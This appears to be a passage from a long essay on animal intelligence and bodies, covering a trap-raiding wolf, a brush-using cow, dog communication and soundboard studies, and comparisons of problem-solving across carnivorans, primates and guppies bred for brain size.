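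On 14 February 2025 a camera filmed another wolf pulling the line of a trap that was only partly underwater. When the camera triggered again eight minutes later, that trap and a second one were on the beach without their bait cups. Even after the team installed permanent cameras, the footage of the first wolf remained the only film of a wolf retrieving a fully submerged trap. More traps went missing from their places or were damaged, but no camera was on them, so nobody can say which animals were responsible.

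Artelle and Paquet think the first wolf probably understood that the buoy led to a line and the line led to a trap with food in it. They acknowledge that she could have learned the routine by trial and error, but argue that some understanding may be the simplest explanation when an animal performs many steps repeatedly and efficiently. However, practice also makes an animal efficient, and someone who saw only the finished version of Tony the terrier's gate trick might have credited him with insight too.

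The wolves could have learned in stages, because of the tides. Many of the traps lie exposed at low water, where a wolf can walk up and take the bait. A wolf that knew those traps might then pull at one in the shallows, and later at a deeper one. As with the gate latch, getting food at each stage would make the whole routine far easier to learn. The wolves may also have watched the Guardians, but the Guardians haul the traps straight up into boats, so a wolf on the beach would still have had to work out its own method.

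The wolf's task resembled the single-string task, which all the dogs managed. It was harder in some ways, since she could not see the trap and had to pull several times, though she may have smelled the bait. But she did not have to choose between ropes. Testing her with two traps in clear shallows, with their lines crossed, would show whether she followed the connection between line and trap or just pulled whichever line was nearest.

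Smithsonian magazine's *Watch a Wolf Cleverly Raid a Crab Trap for a Snack* reports that experts disagree about whether to call this tool use. The usual definition seems to exclude it, because the animal must position the tool itself and the Guardians had tied the line to the trap. Artelle and Paquet suggest making an exception for such a long sequence, and point out that people also retrieve crab traps by pulling the rope. The biologist Marc Bekoff said that nobody would have hesitated to call it tool use if the animal had been a chimpanzee. He may be right about the bias, but a chimpanzee that pulled the same rope would not meet the positioning requirement either.

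Artelle and Paquet also remark that they wrote their paper on a computer they do not fully understand. An animal can likewise benefit from equipment it could never have made, as the wolf did when it used its jaws to rob a crab trap.

### Veronika and the brush

Veronika is a Swiss Brown cow who was 13 when the study of her came out in January 2026. She lives in the Austrian village of Nötsch as the pet of Witgar Wiegele, a farmer and baker. When she was three or four, she began to pick up fallen branches and scratch herself with them. Wiegele had not taught her to do this, but he later gave her sticks and rakes, according to Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence*. Roth (2026) recounts in *Watch Veronika the brown cow pick up a rake to scratch herself* that she was clumsy at first and improved over about nine years.

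A video of Veronika the cow reached Alice Auersperg, a cognitive biologist at the University of Veterinary Medicine Vienna who had just published a book about inventive animals. Auersperg told DW (*Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself*, 2026) that such a clip might be a deepfake or show a heavily trained animal. She and her colleague Antonio Osuna-Mascaró therefore visited the cow, and he stayed for several weeks to run an experiment.

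In each trial, he laid a deck brush on the ground with the bristles pointing left or right at random. He recorded which end Veronika used and where she scratched. DW reports 70 trials in total. Nautilus' *The “Far Side” Had It All Wrong* (2026) mentions a series of 10, which may have been one session.

Veronika lifted the brush with her tongue and wedged it into the gap between her front and back teeth, which held it steady while she turned her neck. She scratched only the rear half of her body, which she could not easily reach otherwise. She used the bristled end 2.5 times as often as the handle. If each of the 70 trials counted once, she used the bristles 50 times and the handle 20 times. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 70 trials, so she was almost certainly not picking an end at random.

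The researchers had expected her to prefer the bristles and at first took her use of the handle for a mistake. Then they noticed that it depended on where she was scratching:

| Part of the body | End of the brush | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Back and other thick-skinned upper areas | Bristles | Long, broad strokes |
| Udder, belly and other soft areas | Handle | Careful pushes |

Using different parts of one object for different jobs is rare. The only solid evidence of it in other animals had come from chimpanzees, according to *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, Vetmeduni's account of the study. Shumaker, who took no part in the research, told Roth that there was absolutely no question that Veronika was using a tool. Random placement rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that she used whichever end was nearer.

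Veronika may have learned by trial and error where to use the bristles. Stiff bristles presumably feel good on a cow's back and unpleasant on its udder, and she had years to find this out. Scratching makes this learning easy because she can feel the result of each movement at once. A cow that used a stick to knock down apples would have to judge the result at a distance, and would often get nothing for a nearly correct attempt.

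Still, the study is good evidence that the cow's tongue, teeth and flexible neck were enough to handle a broom, even though a cow's body seems poorly suited to it.

### How much one animal can show

One well-documented animal can refute the claim that no animal with its kind of body can do something. Veronika's use of a brush shows that an animal with only hooves and a mouth can use tools, even if no other cow ever picks up a stick. Like a trained dog's performance, her brush use puts a lower limit on the ceiling, M(C), in this case for a cow's body.

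The case doesn't show how common the ability is, because all seventy trials were with one cow, Veronika, out of about 1.5 billion cattle worldwide. Christian Nawroth, who studies farm animals, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study could reveal a capacity but not its prevalence (*It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use tools*, 2026). There are anecdotes of cattle in South Asia using tools, and Defector's *Veronika The Cow’s Record Scratch* mentions films of other cattle scratching themselves with branches. These don't show how common tool use is either, because nobody knows how many cattle had a suitable branch and didn't use it.

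Published cases make tool use look easier than it is, because animals that ignore a potential tool are unlikely to appear in a journal, and owners do not write to biologists about them. After Auersperg's book came out, many people sent her stories about clever pets, including a cat that used a cardboard box as a house. She followed up the most striking story, which was about a cow. Repeated trials help, because an animal that succeeded once by luck will probably not keep succeeding. The wolf was found in a less selective way, since the cameras were there to find out what was breaking the traps.

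Failure to see tool use is weak evidence too. Suppose researchers gave sticks to 50 young cows for several years and none used one. As many as 6% of cows might still be able to learn to use a stick under the same conditions, because a sample of 50 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

It is even harder to say how much these animals gain from using tools. Sterling's keepers would presumably have fed him anyway. Veronika's tool relieves itching, probably caused by horsefly bites, but doesn't help her find grass. The wolf got bait for only three minutes' work on the beach, but nobody has compared that with what she gets from hunting or counted how often she came away with nothing. Artelle and Paquet point out that an animal may not need tools if it has other good ways to get food.

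These cases don't show that the other animals are too stupid to use tools, either. Osuna-Mascaró told Roth that Veronika was not the Einstein of cows, and he credits her circumstances. Most cattle die much younger, and few have a collection of sticks and rakes to practise with. If he is right, most cows lack the time and objects to learn tool use, rather than the body or intelligence for it. But Wiegele also kept Veronika's mother as a pet, and the reports describe only Veronika as using tools. The mother may never have tried, or nobody may have been watching. A fair comparison would give many cows the same objects from an early age and test their other abilities, to see whether the quicker learners started using the brush first.

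Wild animals may instead lack opportunity because people threaten them. Artelle and Paquet suggest that wolves around Bella Bella are freer to explore because people there rarely hunt or trap them. Wolves elsewhere have to spend more time avoiding people. Coyotes also explore more in cities, where people persecute them less, than in the countryside.

Captive and domestic animals dominate the record of tool use partly because they are safe and have spare time, and partly because people see more of what they do. Safety and spare time can increase tool use itself, while closer observation only makes it look more common. People also know more about a captive animal's past. In *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, Bandini and Tennie (2020) collected cases, mostly from captive animals, of tool use that appeared without a demonstration to copy. They argue that animals of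 many species invent tool use for themselves, and that seeing others may only draw their attention to the right object or place. If so, a single inventor like Sterling needs no special explanation, but each new dingo would have to invent the trick again.

Pet dogs have more of these advantages than almost any other animal. They are safe, they have plenty of free time, and they live among furniture and people with cameras. Yet there are few good reports of them using tools. Apart from the beagle with the chair, Artelle and Paquet mention only dogs that carried hockey pucks on a plastic flying disc and dogs that shaped bones into back scratchers. Some dogs may never think of moving a chair, and owners probably stop others from trying. Many dogs can more easily get something out of reach by looking from it to a person until the person gets it down. Iotchev thought this might itself count as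 overlooked tool use.

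## Experiments on communication between dogs and people

When a dog stares at a biscuit on a shelf and its owner lifts it down, the dog benefits from the owner's hands and height. How much dogs gain this way depends on what they can get people to understand and how much they understand of what people tell them. Researchers have tested both. Since 2018, some owners have also given their dogs buttons that play recorded words, which comes close to testing what the same mind can do with a better way to communicate.

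### Looking to a person for help

In the unsolvable task, an animal first learns to get food out of a container. The experimenter then fixes the container shut and records whether the animal keeps trying or turns to a person. *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2003) used this method to compare young pet dogs with wolves that people had raised in much the same way. Scientific American's *Wolves Are Smart, but Dogs Look Back* reports that the dogs and wolves needed about the same number of trials to learn the tasks, which included opening a bin. Once the tasks became impossible, the dogs looked at a person sooner and for longer than the wolves did.

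Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, tested whether dogs ask for help and wolves don't, using adult wolves and three groups of dogs. Each animal tipped over a container three times to get the food underneath, then had three minutes with a container that the researchers had screwed to a board.

| Animals | Number tested | Number that looked at a person |
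|---|---|---|
| Wolves at a research centre | 15 | 11 |
| Dogs raised the same way at the centre | 14 | 14 |
| Pet dogs in Vienna | 19 | 19 |
| Free-ranging dogs in India | 11 | 11 |

The wolves worked at the fixed container for longer than the dogs, as they had with openable boxes in other studies. Three of the four wolves that never looked at a person spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds on it, which left them almost no time to look. In every group, the animals that spent less time on the container looked at a person sooner and for longer. Once Marshall-Pescini and colleagues accounted for the time spent on the container, the wolves that looked at a person did so as soon and for as long as the dogs.

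Looking back may therefore simply be what an animal does when it gives up. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, also warn that researchers may have overinterpreted this behaviour. But a look can bring help even if the dog doesn't mean it as a request, and the dog may then learn to look on purpose.

The evidence that dogs learn to look back at people is mixed. In earlier studies that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues describe, Labradors that lived in kennels looked back later and for less time than pet Labradors, and dogs trained for sports such as agility looked back more than untrained pets. But free-ranging dogs in India, which rarely have anyone to fetch things for them, looked at people about as much as pets in Vienna did. The free-ranging dogs tested may not have been typical, since the researchers could test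 only strays willing to approach and able to tip over the container.

A dog can rely on people even when it could solve the problem itself. The animal behaviourist Patricia McConnell describes a study in which dingoes took about 20 seconds on average to walk round a transparent barrier to a bowl of food. The dogs were more likely to paw at the barrier, whine, bark and look at their owners. She remarks that dogs are excellent tool users whose tools are people. People are not tools by the usual definition, but they extend what a dog can do. But a dog that waits for help gets nothing when no one is there.

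### Showing people where things are

A dog's stare is little use unless the person can tell what the dog wants. Researchers call a signal "showing" if it both attracts someone's attention and directs it to something. *Effect of shared information and owner behavior on showing in dogs* describes how Miklósi and colleagues first tested dogs for showing. A dog watched someone hide food or a toy out of its reach. Its owner, who didn't know the hiding place, then came in to look for the hidden item.

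The researchers also recorded the dog alone with the hidden object, and with its owner but nothing hidden. A dog might stare at a shelf only because it wants the food there, or whine only because its owner has arrived. If it is showing its owner something, it should look back and forth between the owner and the hiding place more when the owner is present and something is hidden. *Effect of shared information and owner behavior on showing in dogs* reports that the dogs could show their owners the hiding place without previous training.

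A dog needs to convey only two bits of information to point out one of four equally likely shelves. The owner already knows how to reach the shelf and open the tin, so the dog doesn't have to work that out. It gets the result of a long series of actions by glancing once or twice, much as a person does by pressing the button for a lift.

Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite a study in which wolves and dogs with the same upbringing were equally good at showing a person where food was. A dog's mind may therefore not be special in this respect, although dogs are far more likely than wolves to have a cooperative person nearby.

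Dogs are less good at changing a signal that doesn't work. *Are Dogs Able to Communicate with Their Owners about a Desirable Food* (Savalli, Ades and Gaunet, 2014) lists several signs that an animal is communicating on purpose. These include taking account of whether anyone is watching and, if the first attempt fails, both persisting and elaborating. According to *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, dogs persist but do not elaborate, and conditioning might explain their behaviour.

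A person who couldn't speak would soon try something like miming or fetching a related object. A dog's body allows some of this. It could bring an empty bowl, tug the owner's sleeve towards the shelf, or bark only when the owner's hand was near the right tin. Pet dogs sometimes bring a lead or a bowl, but a dog that could invent such signals whenever it needed them could communicate much more with the same jaws and voice.

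### Eyebrows and voices

Dogs can also influence people without directing them to anything. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) found in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* that a muscle that strongly raises the inner eyebrow is uniformly present in dogs but not in wolves. Dogs also raised their inner eyebrows more often and more intensely than wolves did. This movement makes a dog look more like a puppy and resembles a sad human expression, so it may make people want to look after the dog. Kaminski and colleagues suggested that dogs' expressive eyebrows evolved because people preferred dogs that had them.

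Later studies found the muscle in wild relatives of the dog. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, concluded that dogs' facial muscles do not seem to be unique to them. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024) reports the muscle in coyotes, and de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, report it in four wild species from Central and South America. Nobody domesticated coyotes, so the muscle can't have evolved only to appeal to people, though people may still have favoured dogs that used it more. Whatever the muscle's origin, if a small movement of the face makes people more willing to help, a dog can get help with little effort.

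The throat may not be the main thing that stops dogs from speaking. *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!* (Lenkei, Pérez Fraga and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that dogs can lower the larynx while they vocalise, which should let them make a wide range of vowel-like sounds. Even a macaque's vocal tract could produce sounds much like human vowels. Dogs can also learn to vocalise on command, but evidence that they can imitate sounds is very limited.

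In the 1860s Alexander Graham Bell shaped his terrier's mouth by hand while it made sounds. Włodarczyk, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Talking Dogs*, report that he got no more than something like "mamma" and "grandmamma" out of the dog. Most modern dogs that seem to say "I love you" in videos are making ordinary growls, moans and howls, which listeners hear as the nearest human vowels. A dog with a human mind might manage more, though probably not clear speech, since consonants also depend on the lips and tongue. If its owner could reliably recognise even ten of its sounds, it would have a much better way to express itself than any real dog has.

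### A thousand toys and ordinary dogs

People can extend a dog's senses as well as its reach. An owner who saw where a ball landed can point to it. Miklósi and colleagues found that dogs were better than socialised wolves at using a person's touch or pointing to find hidden food. Spoken words can also refer to things in another room.

The dogs best known for learning words are two border collies, Rico and Chaser. Rico knew about 200 toys by name and could often pick out a new toy when he heard an unfamiliar name, presumably because he already knew the other toys' names. Chaser learned more than a thousand names from her owner, the psychologist John Pilley, according to Scientific American. In tests with such dogs, researchers put a barrier between the dog and the person so that the person could not reveal the answer with a glance.

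Researchers call dogs that learn the names of many objects gifted word learners. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2021), the owners of six such dogs were asked to teach them 6 new toy names in one week and 12 in another. The dogs typically learned the names and remembered them one and two months later. *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024) reports a test of five gifted dogs on 12 names after two years. Each dog remembered between three and nine.

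More recent work shows that some of these dogs do more than match sounds to objects. In 2025 Claudia Fugazza's group in Budapest reported that gifted dogs learned one word for toys used for tugging and another for toys used for fetching. The dogs then applied the words to new toys based on how people had played with them, though the toys did not look alike. In 2026 the same group reported that some gifted dogs learned a toy's name by overhearing people talk to each other about it.

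Most dogs can't learn the names of objects. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog* notes that randomly chosen dogs did not learn any even after months of intensive training. One group learned no object names in four months but did learn words for actions. *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* indicates that most companion dogs show no sign of knowing object names when researchers test them, although owners often believe their dogs know some. Breed alone doesn't explain the difference. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, all seven successful dogs were border collies, but 18 other border collies failed.

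Gifted dogs have much the same ears as other dogs, and ordinary dogs can hear the difference between words, since they learn to sit and lie down on command. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to an ideal intelligence test. A gifted dog that knows the names of 29 toys, about average for those that researchers have studied, can get up to log₂ 29, or about 4.9 bits, of information from a single name. Chaser could get about 10 bits. An ordinary dog that hears the name of a toy gets almost no information from it.

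However, the gifted dogs may not be more intelligent in general. *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model* describes their talent as extremely specific, and *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* notes that they also tend to be more playful. They benefit from their talent mainly in games that people play with them, and a village dog that knew a thousand names would benefit only if people used them to tell it something useful.

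### Giving dogs words to press

People taught dogs to communicate with cards and keys before they used soundboards. In the 1880s the banker and naturalist John Lubbock taught his terrier Van to bring him cards with written words such as "Out", "Bone" and "Water". A dog called Sofia later learned to press keys to request things such as a walk or play. In 2018 the speech therapist Christina Hunger gave her dog Stella a button that played the word "outside", then added buttons for other words, adapting a method she used with children who could not speak. Researchers had already tried similar equipment with apes and dolphins.

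Owners usually teach dogs to use the buttons by example. They press "outside" and then open the door, and they open it again whenever the dog presses the button, even by accident. The dog can press a button with its paw or nose, so it doesn't need to grip anything. If a dog already has a lot to say but lacks the voice for it, a board of buttons should help it greatly.

Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, began by testing whether dogs understood the buttons when somebody else pressed them. For 30 dogs, researchers visited the home and ran each trial as follows:

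1. One researcher covered the words on the buttons with coloured stickers, then hid in another room.
2. The owner put on a sleep mask and headphones.
3. A second researcher, who knew only which colour to press and could not hear the word, pressed the button and stood still for a minute.
4. People who did not know which button it was later watched the video and noted whether the dog went to a door, a toy or its food bowl.

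The owners of another 29 dogs ran a simpler version, sometimes pressing the button and sometimes saying the word. Across both groups, the odds that a dog's action involved a toy were about seven times the average after a word for play, and the odds that it involved a door rose about as much after a word for outside. Words for food had no clear effect. The researchers suggested that the dogs may have been full or not expecting a meal at that hour. The dogs responded similarly to pressed and spoken words, and to owners and strangers.

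A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Sound quality impacts dogs’ ability to recognize and respond to playback words* (2025), Higaki, Faragó and colleagues tested 17 ordinary dogs that reliably performed three actions when their owners spoke the commands. The dogs did worse when the same voice came from a loudspeaker, and much worse when it came from a popular brand of button. The button lost most of the sound above 5,000 hertz and weakened some low frequencies. Its makers had designed it for people, who can understand the words despite these losses.

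Seven gifted dogs also did about 70% worse with the button than with the live voice. McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Dogs That Speak* puts their success rate with the button at one in three or four. Picking at random from the 20 toys in the room would be right one time in twenty, so the dogs probably recognised some of the words. But the owner kept asking for the same two toys, which would have made guessing easier.

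Both studies can be right, because the dogs in the first had lived with their buttons, while those in the second had learned the words from a live voice. In another experiment by Higaki and colleagues, gifted dogs learned new toy names only from a loudspeaker. They chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 84% for names their owners had taught by voice. Dogs can therefore learn a distorted word as a sound in its own right. Higaki and colleagues also point out that nobody moved the buttons in the first study, so the dogs could have learned where each one was.

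None of this matters much for a dog that wants to go out. It only needs to know that a certain button gets the door open, because its owner can understand the word. In Popular Science's *Dogs really are communicating via button boards, new research suggests*, an outside expert similarly explained that, to a dog, "ball" may mean whatever the person does when they hear it.

### Pairs of buttons

The largest study of what dogs themselves press is by Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*. Over 21 months, owners logged 194,901 uses of the board by 152 dogs, and 65,682 of their own. About 29% of the dogs' entries involved more than one button. The researchers tested three simple explanations:

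- The dogs might copy their owners. But the words that owners pressed most were only very weakly related to the words that their dogs pressed most.
- They might press anything to get a reward. But most dogs' combinations had more structure than random ones, though some dogs' came close to random.
- They might step on the buttons by accident. But some pairs, such as food with play, turned up across many homes more often than chance would predict, even though the boards had different layouts.

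This is good evidence that many of the dogs tell some buttons apart, but weaker evidence that a pair of buttons means more to them than the two buttons separately. A dog that wants to eat and to play might press both buttons. The analysis ignored the order of the presses, so it can't show that the dogs use grammar.

The owners also decided what to log. Bastos and colleagues thought this was unlikely to distort the results across so many homes, because owners would find different things interesting. But English speakers probably agree fairly well about which pairs of words make sense. If many owners were more likely to log "food" with "play" than "later" with "love you", some of the pattern would come from them. Owners who put related buttons next to each other could also produce a similar pattern, because a clumsy dog would hit both.

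Employees of a company that sells the buttons co-wrote both soundboard studies from 2024. The McGill Office for Science and Society reports that the university laboratory does its own analysis and takes no pay from the company. The researchers are now collecting continuous video from some homes, which should address concerns about selective logging.

### What thirty buttons could carry

If a dog is equally likely to press any of a board's 30 buttons, each press carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. At one press every two seconds, the dog would send about 2.5 bits a second. That is a quarter of a fast typist's rate, which is slow but could still be useful.

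Dogs use very little of this capacity. The median dog in the two-button study made 10.9 presses on each day that its owner logged, and those presses could carry at most 53 bits. At one press every two seconds, they would take 22 seconds. The actual number of bits is lower because the dogs press some buttons far more than others. If a dog reliably tells only four requests apart, such as food, play, going out and attention, each press carries at most two bits, and 10.9 presses carry at most 22.

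Pressing buttons in pairs could in principle let dogs convey much more. Thirty buttons make 900 ordered pairs, so each pair could carry up to 9.8 bits. If order doesn't matter and the two buttons must differ, there are 435 pairs, or 8.8 bits. But the experiments with the best controls show only that dogs respond suitably to words for play and going outside, a choice between two options, or one bit.

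The board would limit a human mind much less. The dog's owner could record the letters of the alphabet on 26 of the 30 buttons. Dogs can easily press a button with a paw, and at one press every two seconds, a dog that could spell would produce six five-letter words a minute, without spaces. Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated his memoir with one eyelid at a twelfth of that speed.

In the early 1960s the writer Elisabeth Mann Borgese gave one dog roughly this opportunity when she taught her English setter Arli to type on a modified typewriter. Włodarczyk and colleagues describe how he could take dictation, but typed gibberish with some recognisable words when she let him type freely. Once, when he had a stomach ache, he typed "a bad a bad doog". Borgese had often asked him to type those words, and she recognised that he might have typed them by chance. Arli was only one dog, and free typing seemed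 to distress him. But the typewriter had enough keys for him to write anything, so it did not cause the gibberish.

A low rate of pressing doesn't prove that a dog has nothing more to say, though. A dog that has been out, eaten and played may have no reason to press anything, and people reward presses that aren't requests only if they notice them. Neither of the 2024 studies measured whether dogs with boards got more of what they wanted than dogs that scratched at the door.

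### Bunny and the critics

The forum post *Your Dog is Even Smarter Than You Think* (2021) made the most enthusiastic case for soundboards. It highlighted Bunny, a sheepadoodle with millions of followers online, who had pressed "stranger" and "paw" when she had a splinter and seemed to use "sound" and "settle" to ask for quiet. The post predicted that a dog taught from puppyhood with as much effort as a child would learn something that deserved to be called language, though it did not predict that dogs would write poetry or do particle physics.

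The main worry about such cases is cueing. In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans stopped tapping when he saw people unintentionally relax slightly at the right number. An owner who stands by a soundboard and hopes for a certain word could give a dog similar hints by leaning, looking or holding their breath.

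The post's author replied that Bunny's owner, Alexis Devine, didn't know about the splinter, so she couldn't have hinted at it. This is a fair answer to the worry about cueing, but it doesn't address the owner's choice of which clips to post. The dogs in the two-button study averaged about 370 combinations each. If one random combination in fifty suited the moment, an average dog would produce about seven clips worth posting, and followers would never see the other 363. McGill's Office for Science and Society compares this to someone who spends an hour trying to draw a perfect circle and posts only the best attempt.

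Owners also supply much of the meaning of the button presses. When wildfire smoke cleared outside Bunny's window, she pressed "is", "went" and, after another look outside, "ouch". Devine took this to be about the smoke. In another video, a labrador called Copper pressed "pool" and "mad", and her owner said that Copper was upset about her broken pool. Włodarczyk and colleagues noticed that Copper did not look angry, and that both buttons were at the edge of the board nearest her.

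They also suggest that owners may be rewarding variety without realising it. In experiments by Alan Neuringer and colleagues, pigeons pecked two keys in sequences of four, which allows 16 patterns. When the birds got food only for a pattern they had not used in the last five sequences, they learned to vary their patterns widely. Praise for every interesting new combination could have the same effect on a dog. This would explain unusual phrases from a single dog, but not why the same pairs turn up across many homes.

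Devine's own account suggests that the longer phrases matter more to her than to Bunny. When Bunny wants to go to the beach, she presses "beach", and that one button is enough for Devine to understand. Devine still sometimes responds by pressing "Bunny", "want" and "beach" herself, or waits silently to see whether Bunny will add anything.

A stricter test could combine a soundboard with the hidden-food experiment. A researcher would show the dog which of four things, such as its ball or another dog, was in the next room, and then leave. Someone who could not see the dog or the room would listen to the button presses and guess what was there. Chance alone would produce about 10 correct guesses in 40 trials, so 30 would be strong evidence that the dog had communicated what was in the room. Researchers would have to count every trial, including those in which the dog wandered off.

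### People who say no

A dog that needs a person's hands to get something is more limited than one that can use its own paws, because the person can refuse. The owner also chooses which words go on the button board and decides what happens after each press. Lubbock's dog Van tended to pick the cards that brought what he liked best. Włodarczyk and colleagues note that modern training manuals avoid this problem by favouring rewards such as play and going out over food. They also recommend a "no" button for the owner.

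A cleverer dog could do better even with an owner like this. It could learn who gives in most easily, ask for a walk just as somebody puts on their shoes, or offer to drop a stolen sock in exchange for cheese. Many dogs already do some of these things without special equipment.

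## Comparisons across animal species

Bears, crows and apes differ far more in ability than dogs do, but their bodies differ too. A few researchers have at least partly separated the effects of ability and body by giving many species the same easily opened box, breeding fish for larger brains, or giving apes new ways to communicate.

### One box for 39 species

From 2007 to 2009, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues tested 140 animals from 39 species of carnivoran at nine North American zoos. They gave each animal a steel mesh box of food, which it could open by sliding a simple bolt sideways or by tipping the box until the bolt fell open. Smaller species got a half-sized box. The animals had not eaten for 24 hours and could see and smell their favourite foods inside, which ranged from bamboo to a dead baby goat. Each trial lasted up to half an hour, and most animals had about three trials.

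Forty-nine of the animals (35%) succeeded. The results for the six families with the most animals were:

| Family | Brain size compared with that expected for body size | Animals tested | Animals that opened the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | about 22% larger | 13 | 9 |
| Raccoons and relatives | about 8% larger | 13 | 7 |
| Weasels, otters and relatives | about as expected | 17 | 8 |
| Cats | about 9% smaller | 52 | 15 |
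| Hyenas | about 17% smaller | 7 | 2 |
| Dogs, wolves and relatives | about 21% larger | 25 | 6 |

Species with large brains for their bodies did better, even after the researchers allowed for body mass, family relationships, group size and how long each animal worked at the box. Living in groups made no detectable difference.

The researchers also scored each animal's dexterity on 20 forelimb movements, such as grasping and turning the paw. More dexterous animals tended to do better, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, compared with 0.013 for relative brain size). Plausible effects ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive, so the data don't rule out a large benefit from dexterity.

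The researchers' comparison of statistical models is another reason for caution. They scored each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for complexity, and lower scores are better. A model with only brain size and body mass scored 296.6. One with only working time, dexterity and the variety of things the animal tried scored 288.5, and the best model, which included all of these measures and others, scored 283.2. The animals' behavior at the box therefore predicted success better than their brain size did, though adding brain size helped. Some of this may reflect effort, because an animal that works harder has more chances to show its dexterity.

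The dog family fits the overall pattern badly. Its members and the bears had similar brain sizes relative to their bodies, but only 24% of the dog family opened the box, compared with 69% of the bears. Bears' more versatile forepaws may explain the gap, but so may differences in strength, persistence or how the animals explore objects. Neuron counts don't help explain the gap. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that a golden retriever has more neurons in its cerebral cortex than a brown bear, whose cortex is far larger.

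Raccoons have unusually dexterous paws, and Lea and Osthaus note that they seem to solve string problems easily, while cats do no better than dogs. But dexterity alone isn't enough. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, only eight of 35 raccoons learned to open a box that had a single solution. Those that tried a greater variety of actions on their first visit were more likely to succeed. Since the raccoons all had similar paws, the differences in their success came mostly from how they used them.

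The zoo box, like the tubes with handles that researchers built for dogs, needed no fine grip, so it tested whether a better brain helps with a task that most of the animals could physically do. A better brain does seem to help, at least with this one task. The experiment can't show how often animals in the wild meet such tasks.

### Hands and brains in primates

If better hands make intelligence more useful, animals with better hands should tend to evolve larger brains. Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, looked for this pattern in 36 primate species. They spent 112 hours watching zoo animals handle food and sorted what they saw into eight categories, based on whether the animal used one hand or two, moved its fingers separately or together, and handled one object or two at once.

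A species that could manage a difficult category of handling could usually manage all the easier ones, and 86% of the species fitted this pattern exactly. Species capable of more difficult handling had larger brains for their bodies and did better on cognitive tests. Species that spend more time on the ground also managed more difficult handling, perhaps because they don't need their hands to hold on to branches.

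How an animal handles food depends on its brain as well as its hands, so part of this result could just mean that primates with larger brains use their hands more cleverly. Bones are a more direct measure of the body. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared 95 living and fossil primates and found that species with longer thumbs, relative to their fingers, had larger brains. It estimates that a doubling of brain size goes with a thumb about 9% longer for the same finger length. Human thumbs are very long for a primate's, but about as long as expected for a primate with our brain size and finger length.

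In the notation used earlier, hands and intelligence are complements if

V(I′, C′) − V(I, C′) > V(I′, C) − V(I, C),

where C′ is a body with better hands than C. The same gain in intelligence is then worth more with the better hands. This would explain the primate results and would count against the clever dog, since it would gain less from its mind than a clever monkey would. But it could still gain a lot, because the inequality compares two returns without showing that the smaller one is near zero.

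The primate results also have another explanation. Controlling separate fingers takes a lot of brain tissue, so a species that evolved better hands might need a larger brain just to operate them. Baker and colleagues found that species with longer thumbs tended to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is involved in both thinking and the control of movement. They treat the two as continuous and don't assume that brain size measures general cognitive ability.

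In carnivorans, by contrast, an earlier study found no link between brain size and how skilfully they use their forelimbs to feed. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that primate forelimbs evolved for grasping, while the basic structure of the paw may have prevented carnivorans from evolving much better forelimbs. If so, larger brains must have helped carnivorans in some way other than handling objects better.

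The aye-aye, a lemur, also shows that a brain can partly make up for an awkward hand. Its long fingers, including a very thin middle one, look badly suited to complex handling. But it has a very large brain for a lemur, and it handles food in more complex ways than other lemurs do, using its thumbs to hold the food in place.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

The closest thing to a pure test of intelligence across generations is an experiment in Sweden in which Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. They could measure a fish's brain only by dissecting it, so they let pairs breed first and then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains relative to their body size. They did this in three separate pairs of large-brained and small-brained lines, to make sure that any difference was not an accident of one family. After two generations,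 the large-brained fish had brains 9% larger than the small-brained fish, but their bodies were the same size.

The researchers then taught females to find food by a card with either two or four symbols on it. When they tested the fish with no food present, large-brained females were better at swimming to the right card. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols all along.

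Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no food outside the experiment, so all of them must have eaten during it. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no reliable preference. These replies answer both objections well, but a single test could still favour large-brained fish for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence.

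The large-brained fish also did better in most later tests. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, 96 females faced a task where the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size predicted how well they learned and remembered, but not whether they used an efficient strategy for the switches. Large-brained and small-brained guppies see equally sharply, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, so eyesight does not seem to explain the successes.

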